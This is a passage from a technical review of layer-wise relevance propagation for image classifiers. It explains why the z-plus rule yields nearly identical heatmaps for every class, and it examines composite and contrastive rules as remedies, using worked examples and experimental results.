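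The vector $r_n$ contains the logit in the position of the explained class and zeros elsewhere. The heatmap $r_0$ is therefore the logit times one column of the product $Z_1 \cdots Z_n$, and changing the class selects another column. If the columns of the product are nearly equal, the heatmaps are too.

These matrices have no negative entries, and each column sums to 1. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, therefore treat the z-plus rule as the transition law of a Markov process that runs backwards through the network. A random walk starts at the output neuron of the explained class and moves down one layer at a time, choosing each next neuron with a probability equal to its share. The heatmap divided by the logit gives the probability that the walk ends at each pixel. The class determines only the starting neuron,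 which usually has very little effect on where a long random walk ends.

### Two matrices worked by hand

Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the same matrix, with columns (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6). The entries of the two columns differ by 0.3. Multiplying by another copy of the matrix replaces the columns with weighted averages of the old ones:

$$0.7\,(0.7, 0.3) + 0.3\,(0.4, 0.6) = (0.61, 0.39), \qquad 0.4\,(0.7, 0.3) + 0.6\,(0.4, 0.6) = (0.52, 0.48).$$

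Now they differ by 0.09. Each further layer multiplies the difference by 0.3 again.

LRP-0 matrices can have negative entries, and those that do no longer average the relevance values. For example, if the matrix at each layer has columns (2, −1) and (−1, 2), which also each sum to 1, every layer triples the difference between the two relevance values.

| Layers | Non-negative columns | Difference | Signed columns | Difference |
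|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 | (2, −1) and (−1, 2) | 3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 | (5, −4) and (−4, 5) | 9 |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) and (0.567, 0.433) | 0.0081 | (41, −40) and (−40, 41) | 81 |

After four layers the non-negative matrix gives the two classes almost the same heatmap, and the signed matrix gives them almost opposite ones. (The signed columns also end up close to a single line, but they point in opposite directions along it. This comes from repeating one matrix, which a real network doesn't do.)

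Similar heatmaps are a fault only where the logits depend on the inputs differently. If all the weights are positive, they may hardly do so, but negative weights can separate the classes. Take inputs $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and two layers whose weights are the fractions above. The upper hidden neurons are

$$g_1 = 0.61x_1 + 0.39x_2 = 1, \qquad g_2 = 0.52x_1 + 0.48x_2 = 1 .$$

Let the output layer subtract one from the other:

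$$A = 5g_1 - 4g_2 = 0.97x_1 + 0.03x_2, \qquad B = -4g_1 + 5g_2 = 0.16x_1 + 0.84x_2 .$$

Both logits are 1. The network has no biases and all its ReLUs are active, so it is linear here and the correct heatmaps are undisputed. They are (0.97, 0.03) for A and (0.16, 0.84) for B, and LRP-0 gives exactly these. The z-plus rule assigns all of A's relevance to $g_1$ and all of B's to $g_2$, which gives (0.61, 0.39) for A and (0.52, 0.48) for B. It ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$ for class B, even though setting $x_2$ to zero would lower B from 1 to 0.16. The z-plus rule leaves out the subtraction in the output layer that distinguishes the two classes.

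### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Sixt and colleagues concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, A_3, \ldots$ that approaches a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product of the sequence converges to a rank-one matrix:

$$A_1 A_2 A_3 \cdots = c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T} .$$

A rank-one matrix $c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T}$ maps every vector $v$ to a multiple of $c$, because $(c\,\gamma^{\mathsf T})v = (\gamma^{\mathsf T} v)\,c$. For the z-plus rule, $c$ is a heatmap, and the class affects only the scalar $\gamma^{\mathsf T} v$ that multiplies it. Rescaling the heatmap for display removes that scalar.

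The proof can be pictured geometrically. The columns of $A_1$ are arrows from the origin, and their non-negative combinations fill a cone. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is such a combination, so it lies inside that cone. The columns of $A_1A_2$ span a narrower cone, which contains the columns of $A_1A_2A_3$, and so on until the cone has shrunk to a single ray.

To make this rigorous, the paper follows $s_n$, the cosine of the widest angle between any two columns of the product $A_1 \cdots A_n$. Scale these columns to length 1 and call them $v_i$. Any two columns of the next product have the form $\sum_i a_i v_i$ and $\sum_j b_j v_j$ with non-negative coefficients, and their cosine satisfies

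$$\frac{\sum_{ij} a_i b_j\, v_i\cdot v_j}{\big\|\sum_i a_i v_i\big\|\,\big\|\sum_j b_j v_j\big\|} \;\ge\; \frac{s_n \sum_{ij} a_i b_j}{\sum_i a_i\,\sum_j b_j} \;=\; s_n .$$

The numerator is at least $s_n\sum_{ij} a_i b_j$ because no pair of columns has a cosine below $s_n$, and the denominator is at most $\sum_{ij} a_i b_j$ by the triangle inequality. So $s_n$ never decreases, which means the widest angle never grows. Since $s_n$ cannot exceed 1, it converges. The rest of the proof shows that if the limit were below 1, $s_n$ would grow by at least a fixed factor infinitely often, which is impossible. This argument fails only if the limit matrix is of one of the excluded kinds.

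The inequality requires every $a_i b_j$ to be non-negative. If a coefficient is negative, a new column can fall outside the old cone, as the signed columns in the table do.

### Whether real networks meet the conditions

Two non-negative columns are orthogonal only if they have no non-zero entry in the same row. For the z-plus rule, this means no lower neuron contributes positively to both upper neurons. In the small network from the first section, $h_1$ gets its positive input only from $x_1$ and $h_2$ only from $x_2$, so the columns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are orthogonal. The output layer has the same two columns. Multiplying such matrices never brings the classes closer together, which is why the z-plus heatmaps for A and B, (2, 0) and (0, 1), had nothing in common. Orthogonal columns are very unlikely in a wide, fully connected layer, because two neurons with hundreds of active inputs will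 almost certainly share some that contribute positively to both. Sixt and colleagues state that such layers meet the conditions.

The theorem requires that the columns not become orthogonal in the limit, because overlap in each individual matrix does not guarantee that the columns of the product become parallel. Take matrices with columns $(1-t, t)$ and $(t, 1-t)$, where $t$ is 1/4 in the first layer and halves with every further layer. The columns overlap in every layer, but the overlap shrinks toward zero. The difference between the columns of the product is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac78 \cdots$, which converges to about 0.29, not zero.

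A zero column belongs to a neuron with no positive contributions from its inputs. Such a neuron can be active only if it has a positive bias, and the z-plus rule then has no inputs to distribute its relevance to. Inactive neurons are not a problem because they receive no relevance.

The theorem's least realistic requirement is the limit over an infinite sequence of matrices. A real network has a fixed number of layers, so the theorem can't be used to determine how similar the heatmaps of a 16-layer network are. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that in a finite network, the upper layers may still change the direction of the result, but with decreasing influence.

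A standard argument about Markov processes gives a bound for finite depth. Define the disagreement between two columns $p$ and $q$ as the share of relevance that they place differently, $1 - \sum_j \min(p_j, q_j)$. For (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the common part is $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$, so the disagreement is 0.3. Let $d_l$ be the largest disagreement between any two columns of $Z_l$. Relevance that two classes have in common at one layer goes to the same places in the layer below. What they don't have in common shrinks at least by the factor $d_l$. The heatmaps of two classes, each divided by its logit, therefore disagree by at most

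$$d_1 d_2 \cdots d_n .$$

With every $d_l$ at 0.3, this is 0.0081 after four layers, as in the table, but with every $d_l$ at 0.9, it is still 0.19 after 16 layers. Whether 16 layers are enough depends on how much the neurons in each layer overlap, which has to be measured.

In an appendix to the paper, the researchers simulated the speed of convergence by multiplying random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. Products of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even when half the matrix entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns agreed to within the computer's rounding error. However, the simulation treated every convolution as covering a single position, so it modelled how channels mix but not how positions mix.

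### Why convolutions converge more slowly

A neuron in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small patch of the layer below. Two neurons far apart share no inputs, so their columns are orthogonal and the disagreement $d_l$ is 1. A single convolutional layer therefore cannot merge relevance from opposite sides of an image. Several layers in a row can begin to, because each one widens the patch a neuron is connected to. With 3×3 filters, the patch is three positions wide after one layer, five after two, and seven after three.

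Convergence can therefore be local or global. If it is only local, the upper layers cannot change the heatmap's pattern at a given place, but they can make that place brighter or darker. If it is global, they cannot change the brightness either. A 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each position and ignores neighbouring positions, produces only local convergence.

Two features of common image networks speed up global convergence. In VGG-16, the relevance first passes through three fully connected layers, where it can merge across the whole image before reaching any convolution. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, but its last stack of convolutions works on a 7×7 grid. Sixt and colleagues point out that even a few 3×3 filters cover most of a grid that small.

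### Which rules the theorem covers

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD), the theory behind most of LRP's rules, uses the z-plus rule for every layer that follows a ReLU. For the input layer, it uses special rules designed to keep relevance non-negative. All of DTD's matrices are therefore non-negative, so the theorem applies to the whole backward pass. The theorem also applies to excitation backpropagation, a separate attribution method that uses the z-plus rule.

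This argument doesn't apply to LRP-0 because its matrices have negative entries. In ReLU networks, LRP-0 equals gradient times input, so it uses the signed weights of every layer. The alpha-beta rule with $\beta$ above zero and the gamma rule with a finite $\gamma$ also have negative entries. Negative entries alone don't prove that a rule gives different heatmaps for different classes, so this has to be measured for each of these rules.

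### Switching the class

Sixt and colleagues ran their experiments on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet, and on a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. They used 200 validation images. In the class-switch test, they computed one heatmap for an image's true class and another for a randomly chosen class, then measured their structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

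The score was very close to 1 for the z-plus rule and the other converging methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the remaining methods. The methods fell into the same two groups on ResNet-50. In one example, the researchers used the z-plus rule on VGG-16 to explain the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" for the same image. With both heatmaps scaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference was 0.000371.

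The other methods' scores of 0.4 to 0.8 are weak evidence of how good those methods are, since noise also lowers structural similarity. But a score near 1 indicates a fault unless the two logits depend on the image in the same way, which is unlikely for a class picked at random from ImageNet's thousand.

In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018), Gu, Yang and Tresp applied the z-plus rule to every layer except the first in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each image, they made a heatmap for each of the three highest-scoring classes and a fourth for ten classes together, drawn at random from the top hundred. The four heatmaps were almost identical. In photographs of zebras with elephants, the heatmaps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each highlighted both animals. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the top class with the runner-up on VGG-16 and report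 that every rule they tested except LRP-0 ranked the pixels almost identically for both. Some agreement is to be expected because a runner-up is often a similar class, but the LRP-0 result suggests that the two logits do depend on the pixels differently.

The sensitivity of LRP-0 comes with instability. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to an image, the LRP-0 heatmap changed by 1.5%, while those of the other rules changed by 0.06% to 0.11%. They prove that the z-plus heatmap stays continuous when a single ReLU switches on or off, whereas the LRP-0 heatmap can jump. The averaging that makes z-plus heatmaps nearly the same for every class probably also makes them more stable, because it damps any change that begins in the upper layers.

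Sixt and colleagues suggest that users of z-plus heatmaps did not notice the effect sooner because the usual datasets made it hard to see. Most ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images contain one object, so a heatmap that outlines the object looks right for the predicted class, and few people request one for another class. When a heatmap did look wrong, it was easy to blame the network. They add that the insensitivity to class may do little harm in some applications, such as a study that used the z-plus rule to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where low-level features are predictive and little in the image supports a competing class.

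### Measuring convergence layer by layer

The class-switch test compares only the finished heatmaps. Sixt and colleagues introduced a metric, cosine similarity convergence, to trace where in the backward pass the information disappears. They choose a layer, replace its relevance with a vector of normally distributed random numbers, and propagate it down using the rule being tested. They repeat this with a second random vector and compute the cosine of the angle between the two results at every layer along the way.

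Two high-dimensional random vectors are almost perpendicular, so their cosine starts near 0. If the layers in between act as a rank-one matrix, they map both vectors to multiples of the same vector, and the cosine becomes 1 or −1. The researchers used five random vectors per image, for a total of 1,000 paths, and reported the median.

Every method tested except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. The z-plus rule was among the fastest to converge, and its median exceeded 0.999999 on the six-layer CIFAR-10 network. Networks much shallower than those in common use therefore already come very close to the limit, which addresses much of what the theorem leaves open about finite depth.

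In convolutional layers, the researchers compute the cosine separately at each position, so local convergence is enough to produce a high score. A value near 1 means that both random vectors produce the same mixture of channels at that position, but they may still send different amounts of relevance to it. The class-switch test is better evidence for global convergence because it compares whole heatmaps.

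In another experiment, Gu and colleagues used the z-plus rule to explain eight active neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer, for an image that the network classified as a toyshop. Relevance that starts there passes only through the convolutional part of the network, and the eight heatmaps were still almost the same. They did not show that the neurons were responding to different things. The researchers tested this with a contrastive variant of LRP, which subtracts a heatmap for an opposite concept. They used it to find a small patch of the image for each neuron, then replaced the patch with average pixel values. The neuron for which they had chosen the patch often had the largest drop in activation.

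### How much negative relevance is enough

If dropping negative contributions causes the convergence, restoring them should prevent it. The alpha-beta rule restores some of them, but Sixt and colleagues found that it still converges with the common choice of $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$. With $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, it converged considerably on ResNet-50 and less strongly on VGG-16, where its heatmaps also became noisier.

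By the finite-depth argument, a rule with negative entries can still converge. The alpha-beta matrix is $\alpha Z^+ - \beta Z^-$, where $Z^+$ contains each neuron's shares of positive contributions and $Z^-$ its shares of negative ones. If every neuron has both kinds, the columns of both matrices sum to 1, and each matrix shrinks the difference between two classes, multiplying it by at most the matrix's largest disagreement, $d^+$ or $d^-$. The combined matrix multiplies the difference by at most $\alpha d^+ + \beta d^-$. If both disagreements are 0.3, this factor is 0.9 for $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, and the classes still merge, though slowly. For $\alpha = 5$, $\beta = 4$, it is 2.7, and the difference may grow.

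DeepLIFT, with its comparison to a reference input, gives a more direct test of the cause. It also keeps positive and negative relevance separate, but lets each feed the other. For inputs whose activation is above the reference, its rule for positive relevance in a linear layer is

$$r_l^{+} = (W^{+})^{\mathsf T}\, r_{l+1}^{+} + (W^{-})^{\mathsf T}\, r_{l+1}^{-},$$

where $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and the negative weights. The second term is positive because it multiplies negative weights by negative relevance. It credits an input that suppresses a neuron which counts against the class, and the z-plus rule has no counterpart to it.

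Sixt and colleagues then removed this exchange, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. In theory, both chains should now converge, because the positive chain is a product of non-negative matrices, and every two successive matrices in the negative chain have a non-negative product. The altered DeepLIFT did converge, about as fast as the z-plus rule, although numerical instabilities spoiled the measurement in the first layers of ResNet-50. This is the strongest evidence for their explanation, because the two versions of DeepLIFT differ only in whether the signs can mix.

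A method can produce nearly the same heatmap for every class without relying on non-negative matrices. Guided backpropagation, an older method, passes the gradient backwards but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Because this clipping depends on the relevance itself, no fixed matrix describes a layer and the theorem does not apply. Even so, the method's heatmaps changed little when the researchers switched the class or randomised the network's upper layers.

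### Other diagnoses of the same effect

Gu and colleagues had given a different explanation, that ReLU masks and max-pooling switches determine the pattern in the heatmap. Inactive ReLUs and activations that max-pooling discards receive no relevance. The masks and switches depend on the image and not on the class, so the same neurons receive relevance for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, but they describe it as blaming *missing* masks and switches, which is nearly the opposite of the original argument.

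The original argument fails because it would apply equally to LRP-0, whose heatmaps can differ between classes. In the small network, both hidden neurons are active and there is no pooling, so the masks are the same for both classes, but LRP-0 gives (7, −5) for A and (−4, 5) for B. We can know which neurons receive relevance without knowing how much they receive or with what sign. Masks and switches do help explain why z-plus heatmaps differ between images. The matrices depend on the activations, so the single vector they converge to is specific to the image.

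The rank-one theorem does not specify what that vector looks like or explain why it tends to resemble the objects in the photograph. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) answered a similar question for guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, regardless of the class being explained.

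Their argument starts from the filters that respond to a given patch of the image. Each filter's weights are random, but a filter responds only if its weights partly match the patch, so the average of the responding filters points towards the patch. The class affects the result through the weights of the output layer. Guided backpropagation clips these weights to non-negative values, so they only rescale the average, and the patch reappears. An ordinary gradient keeps the negative weights, which on average cancel the positive ones and leave noise. For 3×3 filters on a colour image, they calculate that about a thousand filters are enough for an error below 0.1.

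The proof does not extend to trained networks. For VGG-16, Nie and colleagues show that two neurons in the first fully connected layer have weights with very similar histograms, and infer that the clipped gradients from any two neurons in that layer are almost the same. This inference is weak, since two neurons can have the same histogram and still weight different inputs. Their measurements are more convincing. Over 10,000 ImageNet images, switching between two random classes changed the guided backpropagation image far less than the plain gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby". The gradient image changed greatly, but the guided backpropagation image hardly changed. Gu and colleagues had extended their diagnosis to plain gradients, so these gradient results also count against it.

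Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, also apply image recovery to the z-plus rule. They group it with guided backpropagation under what they call negative filtering rules, which remove terms from the ordinary backward pass so that the result points more towards the activations of the layer below. For one hidden layer of random weights that favour no direction, they prove that the result approximates the input. A second theorem, for hidden neurons whose weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long, shows that propagating relevance that resembles a layer's activations gives a result closer to the input than propagating arbitrary relevance does, so the resemblance can carry down from layer to layer.

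The account fits random networks better than trained ones. When the researchers checked the orthogonality and equal lengths on VGG-16, both held closely with random weights and less well with trained weights, and the trained network's heatmaps resembled the image less. Their treatment of the z-plus rule is also approximate, because it replaces the separate division at each neuron with one constant that they then ignore. Gibaru and Nyiri show that the rule multiplies each ReLU neuron by its own factor, the fraction of its positive input that its negative input does not cancel.

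To test their account against the rank-one theorem, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 instead of randomising them. In fully connected layers they kept only 0.25% of the input neurons. The heatmaps lost much of their content, whereas random weights had left them largely intact. The researchers treat this result as evidence against the theorem, which they take to imply that no change to the upper layers can affect the heatmap. However, the theorem does not imply this for a network of finite depth, and it requires columns that overlap and are not zero. Deleting nearly all the connections can undermine both conditions, so the experiment does not decide between the two accounts.

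They also propose that such a heatmap shows which information the network used, rather than a score for each input. On this view, we should expect the heatmap to be insensitive to the class. This describes z-plus heatmaps reasonably well, since the trained network's heatmaps kept the edges of a bird and lost the branches behind it. But it gives up the claim that the heatmap explains a particular class. In the worked example, the network used both inputs, yet the z-plus heatmap for B ranked them in the wrong order.

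In support of this reading, Zheng and colleagues fed heatmaps back into a CIFAR-10 classifier in place of the images. The classifier's decision changed considerably for one group of images and stayed much the same for another, and the second group contained fewer misclassified images. Because they made the heatmaps with guided backpropagation, the result is only indirect evidence about the z-plus rule. A classifier may also reach the same decision simply because the heatmap looks like the original image.

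## Whether mixing rules across layers restores class sensitivity

The convergence argument against the z-plus rule assumes non-negative matrices in every layer from the output to the pixels. The Berlin group's main practical reply is the composite rule, which uses different LRP rules in different layers of one network and keeps negative contributions near the output. This solves part of the problem, because composite heatmaps do change with the class. But in the versions the critics tested, the class mostly affected which regions were highlighted and hardly affected the detail within them.

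### The recipe and the reasons for it

Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe the practice as it had emerged by 2019. The fully connected layers near the output get LRP-0, or epsilon-LRP with a small $\varepsilon$. The convolutional layers get the alpha-beta rule, usually with $\alpha = 1$ (the z-plus rule) or $\alpha = 2$. The input layer gets either the flat rule, which spreads relevance evenly, or the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule, which is meant for pixels with a known lowest value $l$ and highest value $h$:

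$$R_{i\leftarrow k} = \frac{x_i w_{ik} - l\,w_{ik}^+ - h\,w_{ik}^-}{\sum_j \big(x_j w_{jk} - l\,w_{jk}^+ - h\,w_{jk}^-\big)}\, R_k .$$

The numerator equals $(x_i - l)\,w_{ik}^+ + (x_i - h)\,w_{ik}^-$, and neither term can be negative. Both pixel rules therefore have non-negative matrices, like z-plus. Another version of the recipe uses epsilon-LRP in the middle layers and the gamma rule in the lower ones. Zennit, a software library for LRP, offers such a mixture as a preset called EpsilonGammaBox.

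The Berlin group justifies its choice of rules by what each part of the network does. In an image classifier with a thousand classes, each of the few thousand neurons near the output contributes to several classes, so the group wants a rule there that stays close to the function and its gradient. Features are better separated in the middle layers, but the many stacked convolutions add spurious variation, which the $\varepsilon$ term filters out. In the lower layers, the gamma rule spreads relevance over a whole feature instead of scoring each pixel separately, which makes the heatmap easier to understand. This last reason concerns plausibility, so it does not support a claim of faithfulness.

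The group earlier advised choosing one rule per network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recommends $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ for CaffeNet and reports that z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that composites work well in practice but still lists z-plus in every hidden layer as an alternative default for images, with the advantage of having no free parameter. The criticism of uniform z-plus heatmaps therefore applied to a recommended configuration.

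### What the composite repairs in a small network

The previous section's two-class example had hidden neurons $g_1 = 0.61x_1 + 0.39x_2$ and $g_2 = 0.52x_1 + 0.48x_2$, both equal to 1, and outputs $A = 5g_1 - 4g_2$ and $B = -4g_1 + 5g_2$. Z-plus in both layers ranked the inputs in the wrong order for B. If we use LRP-0 at the output and z-plus below, the hidden neurons get relevances of 5 and −4 for A, and the heatmap is

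$$5\,(0.61, 0.39) - 4\,(0.52, 0.48) = (0.97, 0.03).$$

This heatmap is correct for A, as is (0.16, 0.84) for B. The composite succeeds because the subtraction that separates the classes happens in the output layer, where LRP-0 preserves it.

The subtraction can instead happen one layer lower, with two further hidden neurons computing $5g_1 - 4g_2$ and $-4g_1 + 5g_2$ and the output layer copying them to A and B. Both logits are the same functions of the inputs as before, but LRP-0 now only passes A's relevance to the first new neuron, and z-plus then ignores the subtracted term. The heatmaps are (0.61, 0.39) for A and (0.52, 0.48) for B, so the ranking is wrong again. A composite with z-plus in its lower layers can show only those differences between classes that arise in its signed layers.

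### The localisation experiments

Kohlbrenner and colleagues set out to measure whether composites improve on uniform rules. They used VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and CaffeNet, a shallower network, on about 10,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. Both datasets come with a bounding box around each object. The main measure is the share of positive relevance that falls inside the box:

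$$\mu = \frac{R_{\text{in}}}{R_{\text{tot}}}, \qquad \mu_w = \mu \cdot \frac{S_{\text{tot}}}{S_{\text{in}}},$$

where $S_{\text{in}}$ and $S_{\text{tot}}$ are the areas of the box and the image. If a box covers a quarter of the image and contains half the positive relevance, $\mu$ is 0.5 and $\mu_w$ is 2. A heatmap that spreads relevance evenly always has a $\mu_w$ of 1.

LRP's founding paper avoided scoring heatmaps by object outlines, because a network may rely on the background. Kohlbrenner and colleagues tried to rule this out by filling either the object's bounding box or everything outside it with the dataset's mean colours. Filling the box lowered the logit of the true class more, especially for small objects. This supports their assumption that the network relies more on the object than on the background on average, though not for every image.

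| Method | VOC, $\mu_w$ | VOC, $\mu$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 0.532 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.664 | 0.539 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| Z-plus in every layer | 1.486 | 0.403 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 in every layer | 2.128 | 0.480 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.943 | 0.470 | 1.640 | 0.710 |
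| Even spread | 1.000 | 0.322 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

The ImageNet columns provide little evidence about class sensitivity. Each image is labelled with one class, so a method can score well by outlining the object regardless of the class. Guided backpropagation, which barely responds to the class, puts 71.0% of its positive relevance inside the box, compared with 71.4% for the best composite. By the same measure, using z-plus in every layer scores higher than the composite that combines it with LRP-0.

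PASCAL VOC is a better test because a photograph can contain several classes and the researchers scored each one separately, making about 15,000 measurements. Switching the upper layers from z-plus to LRP-0 raises $\mu_w$ from 1.486 to 2.664 on this dataset. LRP-0 in every layer also outperforms z-plus in every layer, even though LRP-0 is noisy. This is good evidence that signed upper layers help a heatmap find the right object.

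In a photograph of a Bernese mountain dog and a tiger cat, the uniform rules highlight the same areas for both classes in VGG-16, whereas the composites separate the animals. One composite applies the flat rule to every convolutional and pooling layer, so that part of the backward pass uses neither weights nor activations. It still separates the dog from the cat, though only as a coarse blob. This suggests that the fully connected layers alone carry enough information to locate the class.

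### What the dense layers cannot change

Sixt and colleagues tested composites with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutions, for both $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$. On VGG-16, random relevance vectors stayed distinct through the fully connected layers and began to align as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. The heatmaps responded to changes in the upper layers, but the researchers observed that the image structure seemed to be scaled only locally.

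To see why, consider the point where relevance leaves VGG-16's fully connected layers. It lies on a 7×7 grid of positions with 512 channels at each. Let $R_{p,c}$ be the relevance of channel $c$ at position $p$. By the equality with gradient times input, this is the channel's activation multiplied by the derivative of the logit, so it can have either sign and depends on the class. Suppose the convolutional layers have converged locally. All 512 channels at position $p$ then send their relevance to the pixels in the same proportions, which we can write as a fixed pattern $\varphi_p$. The heatmap is

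$$\sum_{p} s_p\,\varphi_p, \qquad s_p = \sum_c R_{p,c} .$$

The class affects the 50,176-pixel heatmap only through the 49 numbers $s_p$. Changing these numbers can make a region brighter, darker or negative, but it cannot move relevance from one detail to another within a pattern.

For example, an image might have four pixels and two positions with the patterns (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.3, 0.7). A class with position scores of 3 and −1 gets the heatmap (1.8, 1.2, −0.3, −0.7), and one with scores of −1 and 2 gets (−0.6, −0.4, 0.6, 1.4). The heatmaps look very different, and each correctly shows which half of the image supports the class. But the fourth pixel's relevance is always more than twice the third's in absolute value, even if the second class depends only on the third pixel.

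The formula is an approximation for real networks, because the convergence is imperfect and the patterns overlap, with each grid position responding to a large part of the image. It implies that such a composite can be adequate for showing where the network detected a dog and where it detected a cat. The composite is much less suitable for showing which markings led the network to predict one breed of cat over another, since the evidence for both breeds lies on the same animal.

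ResNet-50's last convolutional stack also ends in a 7×7 grid, but the network averages each channel over all 49 positions before its single fully connected layer. Sixt and colleagues point out that each channel's gradient is therefore the same at every position. LRP-0 gives channel $c$ at position $p$ a relevance of $w_c\,a_{p,c}/49$, where $w_c$ is the weight from that channel's average to the logit. Relevance can still differ between classes after this step, because classes have different weights and the activations vary across the grid, but positions with the same activations must receive the same relevance. The z-plus layers that follow mix relevance across the small grid, and in the critics' tests the composite did not prevent global convergence on ResNet-50.

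### How much of this applies to the gamma rule

Sixt and colleagues did not test composites that use the gamma rule, and the rank-one theorem does not cover them. How far their conclusion applies to these composites depends on how large the rule's negative entries are.

Let $c_k$ be the total size of neuron $k$'s negative contributions divided by the total of its positive ones. Ignoring biases, an active neuron has a $c_k$ below 1. Writing out the gamma rule's shares shows that it is an alpha-beta rule with a different $\beta$ at each neuron:

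$$\beta_k = \frac{c_k}{1 - c_k + \gamma}, \qquad \alpha_k = 1 + \beta_k .$$

Neurons whose contributions nearly cancel pass on the most negative relevance, and raising $\gamma$ reduces it everywhere. In the example with the extra hidden layer, both new neurons have positive contributions of 5 and negative ones of −4, so $c_k = 0.8$. The layer below them has only positive weights, so all these rules give the same result there.

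| Rule in the hidden layers | $\beta_k$ | Heatmap for A | Heatmap for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 ($\gamma = 0$), correct | 4 | (0.97, 0.03) | (0.16, 0.84) |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 1.78 | (0.77, 0.23) | (0.36, 0.64) |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | 0.67 | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.46, 0.54) |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.08 | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.51, 0.49) |
| Z-plus | 0 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |

A small $\gamma$ keeps the ranking right for both classes. At $\gamma = 10$ the rule discards so much of the subtraction that B's ranking is wrong again. For $\gamma$ of 1 or more, $\beta_k$ is below 1 at every neuron, so the rule passes on less negative relevance than the setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, which converged in the critics' experiments. Such a gamma rule would probably also converge in a deep network. Whether it converges for $\gamma$ well below 1 is an open question that only measurement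 can settle. The point about average pooling in ResNet-50 holds whatever rule the convolutions use, because it concerns the layers above them.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) tested LRP on grids of pictures from different classes, measuring how much of the relevance for a class fell on the right picture. It used epsilon-LRP in the fully connected layers, the gamma rule in the convolutions and the $z^{\mathcal B}$ rule at the input, with $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.25. Localisation was high for the larger values of $\gamma$, and also in the limit where the gamma rule becomes z-plus. This result is consistent with both the critics' and the developers' accounts, because finding the right picture requires only regional differences, which the fully connected layers provide. The test does not measure whether the detail inside each picture depends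 on the class.

### Subtracting a second heatmap

Another remedy keeps z-plus throughout and compares classes afterwards. Contrastive LRP, proposed by Gu and colleagues, makes one heatmap for the class $k$ and a second for all the other classes together. In the form that Sixt and colleagues give, it divides each heatmap by its sum, written $n(\cdot)$, and keeps the positive part of the difference:

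$$\max\big(0,\ n(r^{(k)}) - n(r^{(\neg k)})\big).$$

In the two-class network, before the extra layer, subtracting the z-plus heatmap for A from that for B gives (−0.09, 0.09), and the positive part is (0, 0.09). The contrast highlights $x_2$, the input that B depends on more. Unlike an ordinary heatmap, it shows only which inputs favour this class over the others, and evidence that the classes share cancels out.

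The subtraction leaves the backward pass as it was. If $C$ is the product of the z-plus matrices and conserves relevance, the two normalised heatmaps are $Ce_k$ and $Cq$. Here $e_k$ has a 1 for class $k$ and zeros elsewhere, and $q$ contains the other logits divided by their sum. By linearity,

$$Ce_k - Cq = C(e_k - q).$$

The entries of $e_k - q$ sum to zero. If $C$ has converged to a rank-one matrix, all its columns are the same and $C(e_k - q)$ is exactly zero. A contrastive heatmap therefore shows only the part of $C$ that has not yet converged. That part shrinks with depth, but rescaling the image for display hides how small it is. Sixt and colleagues liken the result on VGG-16 to the tiny difference between their cat and spaniel heatmaps.

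Contrastive excitation backpropagation makes the comparison inside the network instead. It replaces the matrix of the last fully connected layer with

$$Z^+_{\text{final}} - N^+_{\text{final}},$$

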